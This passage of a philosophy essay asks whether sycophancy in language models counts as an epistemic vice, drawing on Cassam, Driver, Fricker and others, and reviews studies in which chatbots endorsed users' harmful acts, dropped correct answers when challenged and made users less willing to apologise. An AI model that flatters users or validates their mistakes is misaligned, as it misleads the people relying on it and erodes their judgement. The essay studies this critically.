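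Cassam can exclude some of these conditions in another way, because he also requires a vice to be an intellectual defect. Insomnia and blindness affect what we know, but they aren't conditions of the intellect. He admits that intellectual defects are hard to distinguish from other kinds. The requirement also doesn't exclude the forgetfulness that insomnia causes, which does sound like an intellectual defect, so he needs the clause about criticism to exclude it. He thinks we can criticise forgetfulness only when it is a sign of something else, such as carelessness or ill will. If a man forgets his sister's operation because he never took much interest in it, we are really criticising his lack of interest.

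Cassam says stupidity isn't a vice if it means a lack of intelligence, which a person can't help, but is one if it means foolishness, because we then assume that the person could and should have known better. Driver also excludes stupidity that people can't help. In a passage Dolin quotes, she says we blame stupidity when it seems wilful and "behavior modification is a realistic option". This condition is surprising because she judges traits by their effects, and low intelligence presumably produces plenty of false beliefs. So for her too, bad effects aren't enough to make something an intellectual vice.

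### Acquiring a trait and failing to revise it

Cassam thinks blame requires both harm and responsibility. Any epistemic vice harms people as knowers, but responsibility is harder to establish. He distinguishes two forms of responsibility.

People have acquisition responsibility for a trait if they are responsible for having developed it, for instance through choices they made. Zagzebski, following Aristotle, thinks we acquire virtues through training, practice and imitation, and that this helps explain why we hold people responsible for their character. Cassam finds this implausible as an account of vice, because hardly anyone has to practise being arrogant, even though becoming open-minded may take years of effort.

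People have revision responsibility for a trait if they can change it, however they came to have it. Cassam thinks character traits are usually malleable enough for this. He is less sure about what psychologists call personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, which may be largely fixed. A very agreeable man may therefore not be to blame for his agreeableness, but he could still learn to stop overpraising his friends' novels.

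Cassam distinguishes three kinds of control. Voluntary control is the kind we have over raising an arm, and nobody can stop being closed-minded in that way. We have evaluative control over a belief because it responds to our judgement of what is true. For example, a driver who hears about a traffic jam changes her mind about when she will arrive. Managerial control is indirect, like the control we have over the layout of a room. A closed-minded woman might exercise it by starting every morning with an article she disagrees with, until she finds it easier to listen. Cassam relies heavily on managerial control in arguing that people can improve their character.

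Beatson and colleagues doubt that evaluative control is enough for responsibility. Someone looking out at heavy rain doesn't seem to have much control over whether she believes it is raining. They also object that to be responsible for a vice, a person needs a reasonable chance of succeeding when she tries to improve. Cassam says only that such efforts may succeed or fail. If success would be mostly luck, it seems unfair to blame someone for still having the vice.

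Managerial control raises a further problem, because people can't work on a vice they don't know they have. Closed-minded people, for example, may dismiss anyone who tells them they are closed-minded. Cassam answers that ignorance of a vice is no excuse if only the vice itself keeps a person from noticing it. Beatson and colleagues reply that he has now stopped requiring control. Tanesini interprets him as saying that such people are at fault for being the kind of people who lack the control they need. But Cassam would need a further argument to show that they could have avoided being that kind of person.

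### The indoctrinated dogmatist

Cassam's definition requires only that people can be criticised for their vices, so he can accept that in the hardest cases they aren't to blame for them. He discusses Battaly's example of a young man in the Swat valley indoctrinated by the Taliban. The man didn't choose to become dogmatic. He may also be unable to change, because he doesn't see his dogmatism as a fault and the people around him constantly encourage it. Cassam concludes that the man may not deserve blame but still has a vice.

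One of Cassam's two reasons is that dogmatism isn't by nature impossible to change. Other people can overcome theirs, so the same vice can deserve blame in one person and not in another. This reason is too weak, because it applies equally to the insomniac. Plenty of people are inattentive through carelessness and could stop, but Cassam doesn't conclude that the insomniac's inattention is a vice.

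Cassam's other reason is that the young man's dogmatism reflects badly on him because it defines the kind of thinker he is. Tanesini thinks this needs a clearer account of which traits define a person, and she borrows one from the philosopher David Shoemaker. On his view, a trait belongs to a person's deep self if it helps cause the person's cares and commitments and also fits their content. Arrogance usually meets both conditions, since arrogant people's opinions and concerns express their sense of superiority. Short-sightedness doesn't, even though it may limit what a person can do. Presumably the young man's dogmatism also meets them, because it sustains doctrines he sincerely holds and cares about.

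If Tanesini is right about what Cassam needs, obstructivism isn't purely a theory about effects, because whether a trait is a vice depends partly on facts about a person's inner life. A bad motive still isn't required, since the young man may want nothing more than to know the truth and live by it.

Requiring that a vice be something its bearer can be criticised for may also help with an inconsistency that Dolin finds in Cassam's recent work. In articles from 2023 and 2024, Cassam warns against being too quick to accuse people of vices. He says we should first try to understand their motives, for example when parents hesitate to vaccinate their children. Dolin asks why motives should matter to someone who thinks vices are bad because they obstruct knowledge. Cassam could answer that a parent's motives help show whether the hesitation reflects badly on the parent. The drawback is that motives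 would then sometimes help determine whether a person has a vice, even if they never explain what is bad about it.

### Battaly's dilemma about implicit bias

Battaly argues that Cassam can't explain why people are responsible for implicit biases without making them responsible for poor eyesight too. An implicit bias is an automatic association, such as a link between a racial group and violence, that can influence a person's judgement without her noticing. In a review of Cassam's book, Tanesini notes that he counts such biases as vices and treats them as attitudes. Battaly's example is a woman who sincerely believes that all races are equal but has a bias of this kind. The argument runs roughly as follows:

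1. The woman's bias is an epistemic vice, so she must deserve blame or some other criticism for it.
2. If she deserves blame for something, it also reflects badly on her as a thinker, because everything blameworthy is also reprehensible.
3. Her bias either reflects badly on her or doesn't.
4. If it doesn't, she deserves neither blame nor any other criticism for it, which contradicts step 1.
5. If it does, it must be part of the kind of thinker she is, even though it conflicts with what she believes.
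6. But if a bias that conflicts with her beliefs can be part of the kind of thinker she is, it is hard to see why short-sightedness can't be.
7. In that case short-sightedness would also reflect badly on a person, and nobody accepts that.

According to Tanesini, Cassam would say that the bias reflects badly on the woman and that short-sightedness isn't part of what kind of thinker a person is. This may be the most natural view, but he needs a reason for it. Shoemaker's test doesn't give him one, because the bias conflicts with the woman's commitments and she doesn't identify with it.

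Tanesini rejects step 2. She thinks people can deserve blame for something that isn't part of their deep self, and points out that Cassam already seems to allow this, since he counts a piece of wishful thinking as a vice even in someone who rarely does it. For example, a careful accountant who once convinces himself that a missing receipt will turn up may deserve blame even though the mistake is out of character. Tanesini argues that people can likewise deserve blame for their implicit biases, because they have managerial control over them, but not for short-sightedness, over which they have no control.

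Her answer means that a harmful trait can be a vice either because its owner deserves blame for it or because it reflects badly on its owner. She admits that this looks untidy, but explains that we do different things when we accuse people of vices. Sometimes we hold someone up as a bad example, as Aesop does with a rooster who crows about winning a fight and is then carried off by an eagle. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the rooster could have changed. At other times we want the person to apologise, explain or behave differently, and only a demand for change might require that the person can change.

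This is a reasonable account of why people criticise each other in different ways, but it doesn't fully solve the problem about eyesight. Tanesini says people have control over their biases partly because they can reduce their effects. But a short-sighted man can also reduce the effects of his poor eyesight, by wearing glasses. Cassam might reply that putting on glasses isn't a cognitive effort, but removing the names from job applications isn't much of one either, and it is a sensible way for a biased employer to reduce the effects of her bias.

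A 2025 reply to Battaly uses this similarity to argue that implicit bias is not an individual vice, and so rejects step 1. It builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea, in *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice* (2016), that we can be responsible for a prejudiced judgement without being at fault for it. Suppose a committed feminist has absorbed a bias from the society she grew up in, and it leads her to give a woman's evidence too little weight. She should regret the judgement and try to put it right, but having the bias doesn't reflect badly on her. If she could have noticed and corrected its influence but never tried, she deserves criticism for that failure, just as a short-sighted man deserves criticism for driving without his glasses.

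This answer keeps Cassam's definition intact and lets blame remain one form of criticism. But he would have to drop implicit bias from his list of vices, which many philosophers in the field would resist. They have some independent reason to reconsider. *Implicit Bias and Epistemic Vice* (2020) argues that it is hard to show that an individual's implicit biases are vices, because it is unclear how stable they are and how much they affect behaviour. It also discusses whether groups might have the vice instead.

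People who judge traits by their effects may find another drawback more serious. Two employers could have the same bias and turn away the same good candidates, but only the one who could have corrected the bias would have a vice. Still, anyone who excuses the insomniac has already accepted a similar result, so the 2025 reply seems to require Cassam to give up less than Tanesini's does.

### Retraining and revision

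Cassam developed his conditions for people, so applying them to language models requires inference. A model isn't responsible for acquiring its sycophancy, because it didn't choose its training data or decide which replies to reward. In this respect it is like the young man in the Swat valley, whose teachers chose what he would learn.

Revision is less straightforward, because developers can retrain a model to be less sycophantic. But Cassam says that revision responsibility requires people to be able to change a trait through their "own cognitive efforts". An insomniac who could cure the condition with pills would not be responsible for it in this sense. Retraining seems more like taking pills than like making an effort, and the model doesn't even decide to be retrained. The developers adjust the numbers inside it until its replies improve, and the model needn't recognise that its earlier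 praise was unjustified. If nobody fixes the problem, the developers may well deserve blame, but for what they themselves did or failed to do.

Some kinds of training might be harder to classify. Suppose developers ask a model to find flattering replies among its own and write more honest versions, then train it on those versions. The model's own assessments help produce the change, much as a student's reasoning does when a teacher helps him become less dogmatic. This looks more like managerial control than taking pills does. But people with managerial control can also decide to use it, whereas the developers decided that this review would take place and what it was for.

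A model might also seem to revise itself during a conversation. Suppose a user asks whether it really meant its praise for her bakery plan, and it replies that the plan has serious problems. This reply doesn't by itself show evaluative control, because a sycophantic model might say the same about an excellent plan if the user sounded doubtful. Claude 1.3 similarly backed down when Sharma and colleagues challenged its answers. To show evaluative control, a model would have to withdraw its praise for bad plans and stand by its praise for good ones when users questioned both in the same way. Even then, it would have corrected only one reply, and it might flatter the next user just as much.

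In a note, Cassam mentions a weaker condition from the philosopher Angela Smith, who thinks people are responsible for an attitude if they could in principle revise it through their own rational reflection. A model that reasons about a plan before answering, and drops some unjustified praise as a result, may come closer to meeting this condition. Whether its reasoning counts as reflection depends partly on what kind of thing a model is.

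### Sycophancy and the model as a thinker

Even if a model can't deserve blame, its sycophancy could still be a vice if it reflects badly on the model, as the young man's dogmatism reflects badly on him. We might think it obviously does. If a model agrees with its users about medicine, politics and the quality of their poems, we may learn more about its answers from its sycophancy than from anything else we know about it.

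A trait can affect nearly everything a person does without being part of who that person is. Tanesini says this about some learning disabilities, because people who have them often have cares and commitments that the disability didn't shape. So being sycophantic on every subject isn't enough to make sycophancy part of who a model is.

Shoemaker's test depends on what the model is committed to, which is difficult to find out. Suppose a model always says that it values honesty, and then praises a hopeless plan. If we believe it, its sycophancy conflicts with its commitments, as the egalitarian's bias conflicts with hers, and so doesn't belong to its deep self. But perhaps it says this only because users like to hear it. Then the statement is a result of its sycophancy and isn't good evidence of a commitment. If the same model tells another user that loyalty matters more than honesty, we have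 even less reason to think that it is committed to either. On both interpretations, sycophancy seems to fail the test.

A model might pass this test if it told every user, including those who plainly disagree, that comfort matters more than truth, and behaved accordingly. It would resemble the kind adviser if she cared more about her clients' immediate feelings than about their savings. If a model can care about anything, this model's flattery would express what it cares about, and Cassam would have good reason to say that the flattery reflects badly on it. The tests by Sharma and colleagues show only that replies changed with what users seemed to think or want, not that the flattery expressed anything the models cared about.

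### Criticising a model and reporting a defect

Tanesini thinks that when we accuse people of vices, we express disapproval and don't merely grade them. A mechanic who says that a car's brakes are worn is reporting a defect, but the car doesn't deserve disapproval for it. So we also have to ask whether criticising a model for sycophancy involves more than saying that it works badly.

When Tanesini talks about bad examples, she means that we tell other people not to become like the vicious person. A sycophantic model can also serve as a warning, but the people who most need to hear it are the developers of other models, and it teaches them what not to build. Engineers can learn the same kind of lesson from a collapsed bridge.

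We could also demand a response from the model, such as an apology or a justification. Users have little reason to value an apology from a model that apologises whenever they object, whether or not it was wrong. A justification may be more useful. Suppose the model says that it praised the bakery plan because the rent is low and the street is busy. We can then raise the rent, move the bakery to a quiet street and ask again. If the model stops praising the plan, those reasons probably mattered, but if it stops only when the user sounds less hopeful, they probably didn't. In that case, the justification mainly shows that the model responds to the wrong things.

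Human flatterers also often give reasons that have nothing to do with their praise. The kind adviser may talk about the rent when she only wants her client to feel good. But if someone shows her the failed bakeries, she can see what was wrong with her advice and resolve to check next time. If a model with a memory of past conversations stopped flattering a user who complained, it might have learned to give accuracy more weight, or it might only have learned that this user prefers bluntness. We could tell which by checking whether it also became more candid with users who still wanted praise.

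A model that can't respond to criticism might still have a vice, since Cassam thinks we can criticise the young man in the Swat valley even if he will never change. But criticising him depends on his dogmatism being part of who he is as a thinker, and it is doubtful that we can say the same of a typical model's sycophancy. If we can't, calling the model sycophantic is probably closer to what the mechanic says about the brakes.

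### Vice without the clause

Vice-reliabilists have no such clause, so they avoid all these questions. They can call the egalitarian's bias a vice if it regularly produces false beliefs. Battaly's dilemma doesn't arise for them because it depends on denying that short-sightedness is a vice, and they accept that it is one.

Suppose one proofreader misses forty errors in every book because she can't be bothered to read the footnotes, and another misses as many because his eyesight is failing. A publisher who only wants clean books has the same reason not to hire either. A vice-reliabilist can say that both have a vice, and calling it a vice helps identify whose work needs checking. Cassam would say that only the first proofreader has a vice. His answer fits how most of us would treat them, since we would complain to her but help him find better glasses.

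Even Dolin, who denies that the clause about criticism explains what is bad about a vice, accepts that it can help philosophers identify the traits they are trying to explain. Without the clause, a theory of vice has to cover poor eyesight, poor memory and dementia as well as arrogance and dogmatism, and it may explain little about what arrogance and dogmatism share apart from their results.

Vice-reliabilism makes it much easier to call a model's sycophancy a vice. If the sycophancy regularly leaves users with false beliefs, and we count those among its bad results, that could be enough to make it a vice, whether or not the model can change itself or cares about anything. But someone who calls it a vice on these grounds isn't criticising the model, any more than an optician criticises a patient by telling him that he is short-sighted.

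## Can something that is not a person have such a vice?

Unlike the short-sighted patient, a language model isn't a person, and a theory that doesn't require a bad motive can still limit vices to certain kinds of things. Driver defines a vice as a character trait with systematically bad effects, and Hartman takes "character trait" here to mean a psychological disposition. Cassam lists character traits, attitudes and ways of thinking as the things that can be epistemically vicious. On either account, something without a psychology can't have a vice, however much harm it does.

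Hartman explains that Driver requires a moral virtue to be a psychological disposition, but doesn't require it to involve good intentions or any other particular psychology. Dark hair would not be a moral virtue even if it made everyone who saw it kinder, because it isn't in the mind. The kind adviser's habit of praising every plan is in her mind, so it can be a vice, and its effects decide whether it is one. A chatbot's habit of praising every plan might be ruled out regardless of its effects, because a chatbot may not have a mind.

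### Knives, eyes and scales

An older use of the word has no such limit. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes that a thing's function is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else. A gardener could cut a vine branch with a carving knife, but a pruning knife does it best, so cutting vine branches is the pruning knife's function. A thing's virtue is whatever makes it perform its function well, and its vice is whatever makes it perform its function badly. The virtue of eyes is sight, and their vice is blindness. Socrates then applies this idea to the soul and concludes that justice is its virtue. Sosa uses "virtue" in this sense when he claims that eyes and knives have virtues.

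Fricker (2009), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, contrasts this conception, on which a virtue is simply an excellence or skill, with Aristotle's, which demands more of a person's motives. She thinks the two suit different virtues. Kindness depends mostly on a person's attitude, while vigilance depends mostly on how well the person performs. Similarly, cruelty seems to depend mostly on attitude and negligence on performance. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because the ordinary word concerns attitude and the researchers' definition concerns performance.

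Plato's use covers too much. Suppose an airport luggage scale always reads two kilograms too low. Every day 300 travellers weigh their bags on it and leave with a false belief about their bags' weight, and 40 of them have to pay a fee at the desk as a result. If bad effects were enough for a vice, the scale would have both an epistemic vice and a moral one. Most people would say the scale is broken and would find it odd to call it vicious.

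Driver discusses a similar case, in which a person's pleasant smell calms every room. She denies that the smell is a moral virtue, but according to Hartman she allows that it may be a virtue in some other sense. A defender of a consequence-based account could likewise accept that the scale has a vice, in a thin sense that means little more than "defect". Or the defender could exclude the scale, either by requiring a vice to belong to a mind or by requiring its bearer to be open to criticism. This choice greatly affects what the defender can say about a language model.

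### Requiring a mind

It isn't obvious why someone who judges traits by their effects should care whether the cause of those effects is psychological. Driver's practical reason for judging character is that we want to know whom to rely on, but travellers also want to know which scale to rely on. The aim of her theory gives her a better reason. Hartman says that Driver wants her account to be at least as good as its Aristotelian and Kantian rivals, and that one test is how well it fits people's existing idea of moral virtue. People don't ordinarily think smells or scales have moral character. This is a fair defence, but it bases the limit on ordinary usage, not on the idea that effects matter. Driver is willing to override ordinary intuitions about the few Mutors who enjoy beating children, so a critic could ask why she defers to such intuitions here.

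Whether a language model meets the requirement depends on what counts as a psychology. A sycophantic model's reply changes with what the user seems to believe, so something in the model must register the user's opinion. This makes it look much more like a flatterer than the scale, which gives everybody the same error. But sensitivity to an audience doesn't seem to be enough for a vice. A scale with a camera might take two kilograms off whenever the traveller looked worried. Its error would then depend on the traveller's state of mind, but most people would presumably still deny that it had a vice and would hold its designer responsible.

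Philosophers disagree about what counts as an agent. *Real Life Collective Epistemic Virtue and Vice*, a 2022 chapter on groups, discusses a functionalist analysis, on which groups are agents insofar as they function as agents. Someone who accepts this about committees can't easily rule out a model just because it is made of software. They would still have to show that the model functions as an agent, perhaps by keeping to a goal in different circumstances and changing its methods when they fail. The scale with the camera does neither. By contrast, DeVilling (2025) assumes in *The Polite Liar* that language models have no beliefs or intentional states. If that is right, a model's sycophancy is not a vice on Driver's account, for the same reason that dark hair is not a virtue.

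### Requiring openness to criticism

The demand that a vice be open to criticism excludes the scale too, but it also excludes some things that do have minds. Take a nervous guard dog that barks at every passing cyclist, until its owner stops looking up and misses a burglar. The dog's nervousness is a psychological disposition, and it does harm by keeping the owner ignorant. Driver could perhaps count it as a vice, if dogs have characters. Cassam presumably couldn't, because it would be unreasonable to criticise the dog. (People do speak of vicious dogs, but they usually mean dangerous ones.)

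A language model might turn out to be like the dog. If researchers proved that models have beliefs and preferences, that would remove one obstacle to calling their sycophancy a vice on Driver's account. Cassam's account would still leave open whether the sycophancy reflected badly on the models.

### Accepting a thin sense of "vice"

Someone who accepts that the scale has a vice in Plato's sense can ignore questions about minds and criticism, but has to say what the thing is for. People can disagree about that even with scales. If a dishonest grocer sets his scale to read too high, it does what he uses it for, but not what his customers think it is for.

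The function of a language model is much less clear. *Human-in-the-feedback-loop* (Humphreys 2025), a talk for the Australasian Association of Philosophy, starts from the growing use of these models as epistemic tools, which help people find things out. If that is their function, sycophancy makes them do it badly. But some people use a chatbot mainly for company, and training on human approval adjusts a model to earn high ratings. If earning high ratings were its function, flattery that earned them would be a virtue. Plato's own test doesn't settle the matter, because a chatbot may be better than anything else at replying to any question at any hour, and that doesn't tell us whether the reply has to be true. Applying the thin sense therefore still requires us to judge what we want models to do, which is easier for a research assistant than for a companion.

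Some writers use another thin sense, which compares machines with people. *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers* (Van Eyghen, 2025) considers a functional view of intellectual virtues, on which having a virtue means behaving much as a virtuous person does. Van Eyghen argues that, on this view, algorithms can probably exceed people in unbiased perception and non-stereotypical thinking, but people will probably stay ahead in creativity and intellectual autonomy.

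The argument concerns virtues, but we could extend it to vices and say that a machine has a vice if it behaves as vicious people do. The luggage scale would then have no vice, contrary to Plato's account, because it does its job badly but doesn't behave much like anybody. A sycophantic model does behave like a flatterer, but it gives the same answers as both the greedy adviser and the kind one. If only the greedy adviser has a vice, we can't tell from the resemblance whether the model has one. Driver judges both advisers the same way, so she could use the comparison without this difficulty.

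DeVilling also applies ideas of virtue to models, as "functional dispositions in output" and not as psychological traits. A model with humility would match the uncertainty it expresses to its confidence and refuse to assert what it can't justify. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model reports 70% confidence in its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But if it states every answer flatly, anyone who trusts it will have 15 false beliefs and no warning. Tests of accuracy and confidence alone would miss this fault. Still, a scale can have the same kind of fault if its sensor works but its display leaves off the margin of error.

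DeVilling thinks that models trained on human approval also produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, even though there is no bullshitter, because the reward used in training is indifferent to truth. This seems to go too far. Sharma and colleagues found that truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer a reply, so the reward isn't wholly indifferent to it. Even a reward that was wholly indifferent wouldn't guarantee a model that is, just as a child whose parents praise her only for winning history quizzes may still come to care about history.

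The thin sense may lead us to separate real vices from mere defects, and it matters where we draw the line. Hartman suggests that only dispositions to form good intentions are moral virtues, and that useful smells and useful selfishness are virtues of an inferior kind. If we drew the same line for vices, only dispositions to form bad intentions would be moral vices. The scale would then have no moral vice, but the kind adviser's flattery would also become a mere defect, and we would lose the consequence-based account of moral vice.

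### Institutions

Institutions are the most familiar non-persons that people accuse of vices. In 1999 an official inquiry into how London's Metropolitan Police handled the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, concluded that the force was institutionally racist. The police commissioner had feared that people would take such a finding to mean that most officers were racists, but Fricker stresses that it didn't mean this. The inquiry's Macpherson report has a definition of institutional racism that refers to "processes, attitudes and behaviour" that amount to discrimination, including through unwitting prejudice and thoughtlessness.

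Fricker uses Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment to explain how a group can have a vice that its members lack as private individuals. People make a joint commitment when each lets the others know they are willing to pursue a goal together. Anyone who then drops out owes the others an explanation. A person can be committed to the goal as a member without caring about it privately. In Fricker's example, the committee members of an amateur dramatics society work hard for its survival, though as local residents they wouldn't miss it, because it takes up all the parking spaces on Thursdays.

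Some of the vices Fricker describes involve a bad collective motive. The members of a research team, for instance, might jointly aim to present their findings as proven even if they have to falsify the evidence. But she also describes a night watch whose soldiers play cards, tell jokes and doze without any wicked aim. She says the watch has the collective vice of negligence, which she treats as a lack of skill, so her account doesn't require a bad collective motive.

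Fricker's later work keeps this feature. *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions*, a 2021 handbook chapter, quotes her definition, on which an institution displays an epistemic vice when there are culpable lapses in its collective motivations and goals, in how it carries them out, or both. She developed this definition in a chapter on what she calls inferential inertia, a failure to draw the conclusions that follow from information one has already accepted. For example, a hospital's complaints office might believe a patient's account of a careless surgeon, file it, and never tell the people who plan the operations. This could happen without anyone there wanting to protect the surgeon.

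The night watch doesn't fit the idea of joint commitment well, because its members never commit to watching. Presumably they count as a single group with a vice because the army posted them there together. But somebody also put the luggage scale in the airport to do a job. The difference must be that the soldiers could have taken on their task and are at fault for not doing so.

Fricker holds that an institution has vices only through the people who carry out its procedures, alone or in teams. In her view, the procedures themselves can't literally be negligent, because they have no will and can't earn praise or blame. So if a child protection service has no procedure for passing on cases when a social worker falls ill, its procedures are not literally negligent, though people might naturally call the service negligent. She also excludes traits that arise by accident. If the prejudices of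 a debating society's members happen to cancel out, its debates may be neutral, but the society has at most a "shadow" version of fair-mindedness. She treats accidental vices the same way.

The handbook chapter is more permissive. It calls people who limit vices to individuals and groups "conservatives" and those who would add institutions "expansionists", and notes that a minority would also include policies and doctrines. One of its cases is a government department that keeps publishing inaccurate information because its systems are outdated and its staff communicate badly. The chapter classes this as a vice of performance, and says that on a purely performance-based account, reliably bad epistemic effects are enough for a vice. Such an account omits the culpability in Fricker's definition, which makes the department hard to distinguish from the luggage scale. If we require culpability,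 the department has a vice only if somebody there should have fixed the systems.

Institutions therefore show that it makes sense to say that something other than a person has a vice without a bad motive. But on Fricker's account, this is literally true of institutions because they consist of people. A language model doesn't consist of people, although many people's judgements go into making one.

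### The people who rate the replies

Humphreys asks whether combining human preferences in training can produce a collective epistemic vice, and whether harmful traits that arise this way can count as "non-agential" epistemic vices of AI. This framing avoids treating the model as an agent.

The people who rate replies don't seem to have a collective vice of Fricker's kind. They may work separately and never learn what the others chose, and a rater who prefers the blunt reply doesn't owe the others an explanation. Their combined choices can still produce a tendency that none of them has. Suppose 100 raters each choose the flattering reply over the candid one 55% of the time. None of them would seem especially fond of flattery. But a preference model may learn from their choices that the flattering reply is more likely to be preferred, and an assistant trained to produce preferred replies could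 then flatter almost every time. Fricker would probably call this a shadow of a vice, as she does with the debating society.

Humphreys could respond by revising the idea of a collective vice. Holroyd (2019), in *Bias and Vice*, does this for implicit bias, arguing that we can understand it as a collective epistemic vice if we rethink what such vices are. Even then, the vice would seem to belong to the raters. If a publisher let readers who love salt vote on every recipe in a cookbook, the food would come out too salty, but the love of salt would still belong to the readers.

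### Machines that corrupt people

A model might also matter to a theory of vice because of how it affects its users' characters. In *The dark side of technomoral life*, Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026) complain that AI ethics concentrates on virtues and benefits and neglects vices and new technology's power to corrupt. They introduce the ideas of "techno-vice" and "technomoral vice", with academic life as their main example. In an earlier conference paper, *A Vice Framework for AI*, they warn of corrupting "techno-social systems", which suggests that their concern extends beyond the software.

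Corruption in this sense damages character, so the resulting vices most obviously belong to people. If years of praise from a chatbot made a novelist too vain to accept an editor's advice, the vanity would be hers. The chatbot would have helped to cause it, but something can cause a vice without having any vice itself, as a slot machine can when it makes a careful man reckless. Someone who thinks that machines can't have vices can therefore still use the idea of vice in this way.

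### The model, the product and the developer

When people call a chatbot sycophantic, they may mean the model, which is the trained program; the product, which also includes standing instructions, stored memories, filters and an interface; or the company that developed it. A claim that is true of one may be false of the others.

Suppose a company takes a fairly candid model and adds a hidden instruction to be upbeat about everything customers propose. The product flatters people, but the same model doesn't flatter anyone in a rival's product, so it seems wrong to call the model sycophantic. Suppose another company takes a sycophantic model and instructs it to be blunt. If the instruction works, the product is candid, but the model is still sycophantic, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. A useful test is to ask what one would have to replace to stop the flattery. The effects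 of one product are therefore only indirect evidence about the model inside it.

Whether we treat the model or the product as the bearer also affects which conditions it can meet. If anything here has a psychology, it is presumably the model, perhaps together with its memories of earlier conversations, rather than other parts of the product, such as the subscription page. In Plato's thin sense, the product may be the better candidate, because it is easier to say what a company sells a product for than what a model in general is for.

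The developer is the only one of the three that clearly meets Fricker's conditions, since it consists of people who share goals and can be at fault. Suppose its testers report that a new version praises hopeless business plans. If the managers believe the report but release the version anyway because nobody connects the finding with the decision, that is inferential inertia. If they release it because flattered users stay longer, they have a bad collective motive. If they never test for sycophancy, they resemble the soldiers playing cards. But the developer's vice in these cases would be inertia, greed or negligence rather than sycophancy, since the company itself hasn't flattered anyone. If a second company bought a candid model and wrote the instruction to be upbeat, that company could be at fault, and the developer might have done nothing wrong.

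## Does sycophancy in language models systematically produce bad outcomes?

Researchers usually make a chatbot sycophantic for an experiment by giving it a hidden instruction to be upbeat. They tell one version of a model to support whatever the user says and another to stay neutral or disagree, then compare the people who talked to each. The results apply to ordinary chatbots only if these behave in much the same way without the instruction, so we also need to know how sycophantic ordinary chatbots are.

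### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often eleven models endorsed something a user had done or was thinking of doing. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other seven were models anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama.

The researchers used 11,587 prompts of three kinds. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it on average 48% more than people did. Another 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against all of these users, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The remaining 6,560 prompts described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's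 signature onto some work, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

Cheng and colleagues calculated these rates only from replies that explicitly endorsed the act or explicitly didn't. For a typical model, that was 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts, so an endorsement rate of 47% means about 670 replies, or one in ten of the total. The other replies may still have been harmful, since a chatbot can endorse a plan just by helping with it. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the findings also hold when such implicit endorsements are counted.

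The researchers chose only Reddit posts that the forum had condemned, so the human rate of siding with the user was zero by design, and a model that tossed a coin would have sided with the user half the time. The Reddit figure therefore shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not that they did so to please the user. The result for everyday advice is better evidence of a bias towards users, though the human answers came from professional columnists and the writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than most people's friends.

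Tests that change only the user's apparent opinion, like those by Sharma and colleagues, don't need a human comparison. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses such a test. It compares a model's errors with and without the user's mistaken belief, so questions the model gets wrong either way cancel out.

Developers have since replaced most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared 54 models from eight companies by sending each 60 messages in which a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning. They counted how many of the considerations in each reply supported that leaning, and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models.

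### Willingness to make amends

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had condemned the poster's actions and GPT-4o had endorsed them. They then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do.

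Participants then rated how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how those who received sycophantic replies differed from the rest.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
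| Imagined conflict, with replies presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed source significantly affected these judgments. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

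Participants nevertheless preferred sycophancy. They rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

These effects may not all be bad. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had decided that the user was in the wrong, so people who felt more in the right were probably mistaken, but they had no real relationship to damage. In the live chats, the relationships were real, but nobody checked who was in the wrong, and according to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. A woman who decides not to apologise to a brother who bullies her may have received good advice. The ratings also record only what people intended just after the chat, and some of them may have apologised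 later.

The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In the live chats, the two groups' confidence differed by about one point on a seven-point scale. Sycophancy may have raised confidence, criticism may have lowered it, or both may have happened.

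*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included a neutral chatbot, with a second program removing any validating language from its replies. In one of its studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked slightly different questions, but the result suggests that their use of a critical chatbot instead of a neutral one may account for some of the difference they found.

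### Three weeks of agreement

The main experiment in the same paper followed 1,364 people for three weeks, much longer than the other experiments here. Participants in three groups had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about personal matters, such as a friendship they were thinking of ending. A fourth group used no chatbot. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do real harm, such as neglecting sleep, so bad effects should have been easier to find.

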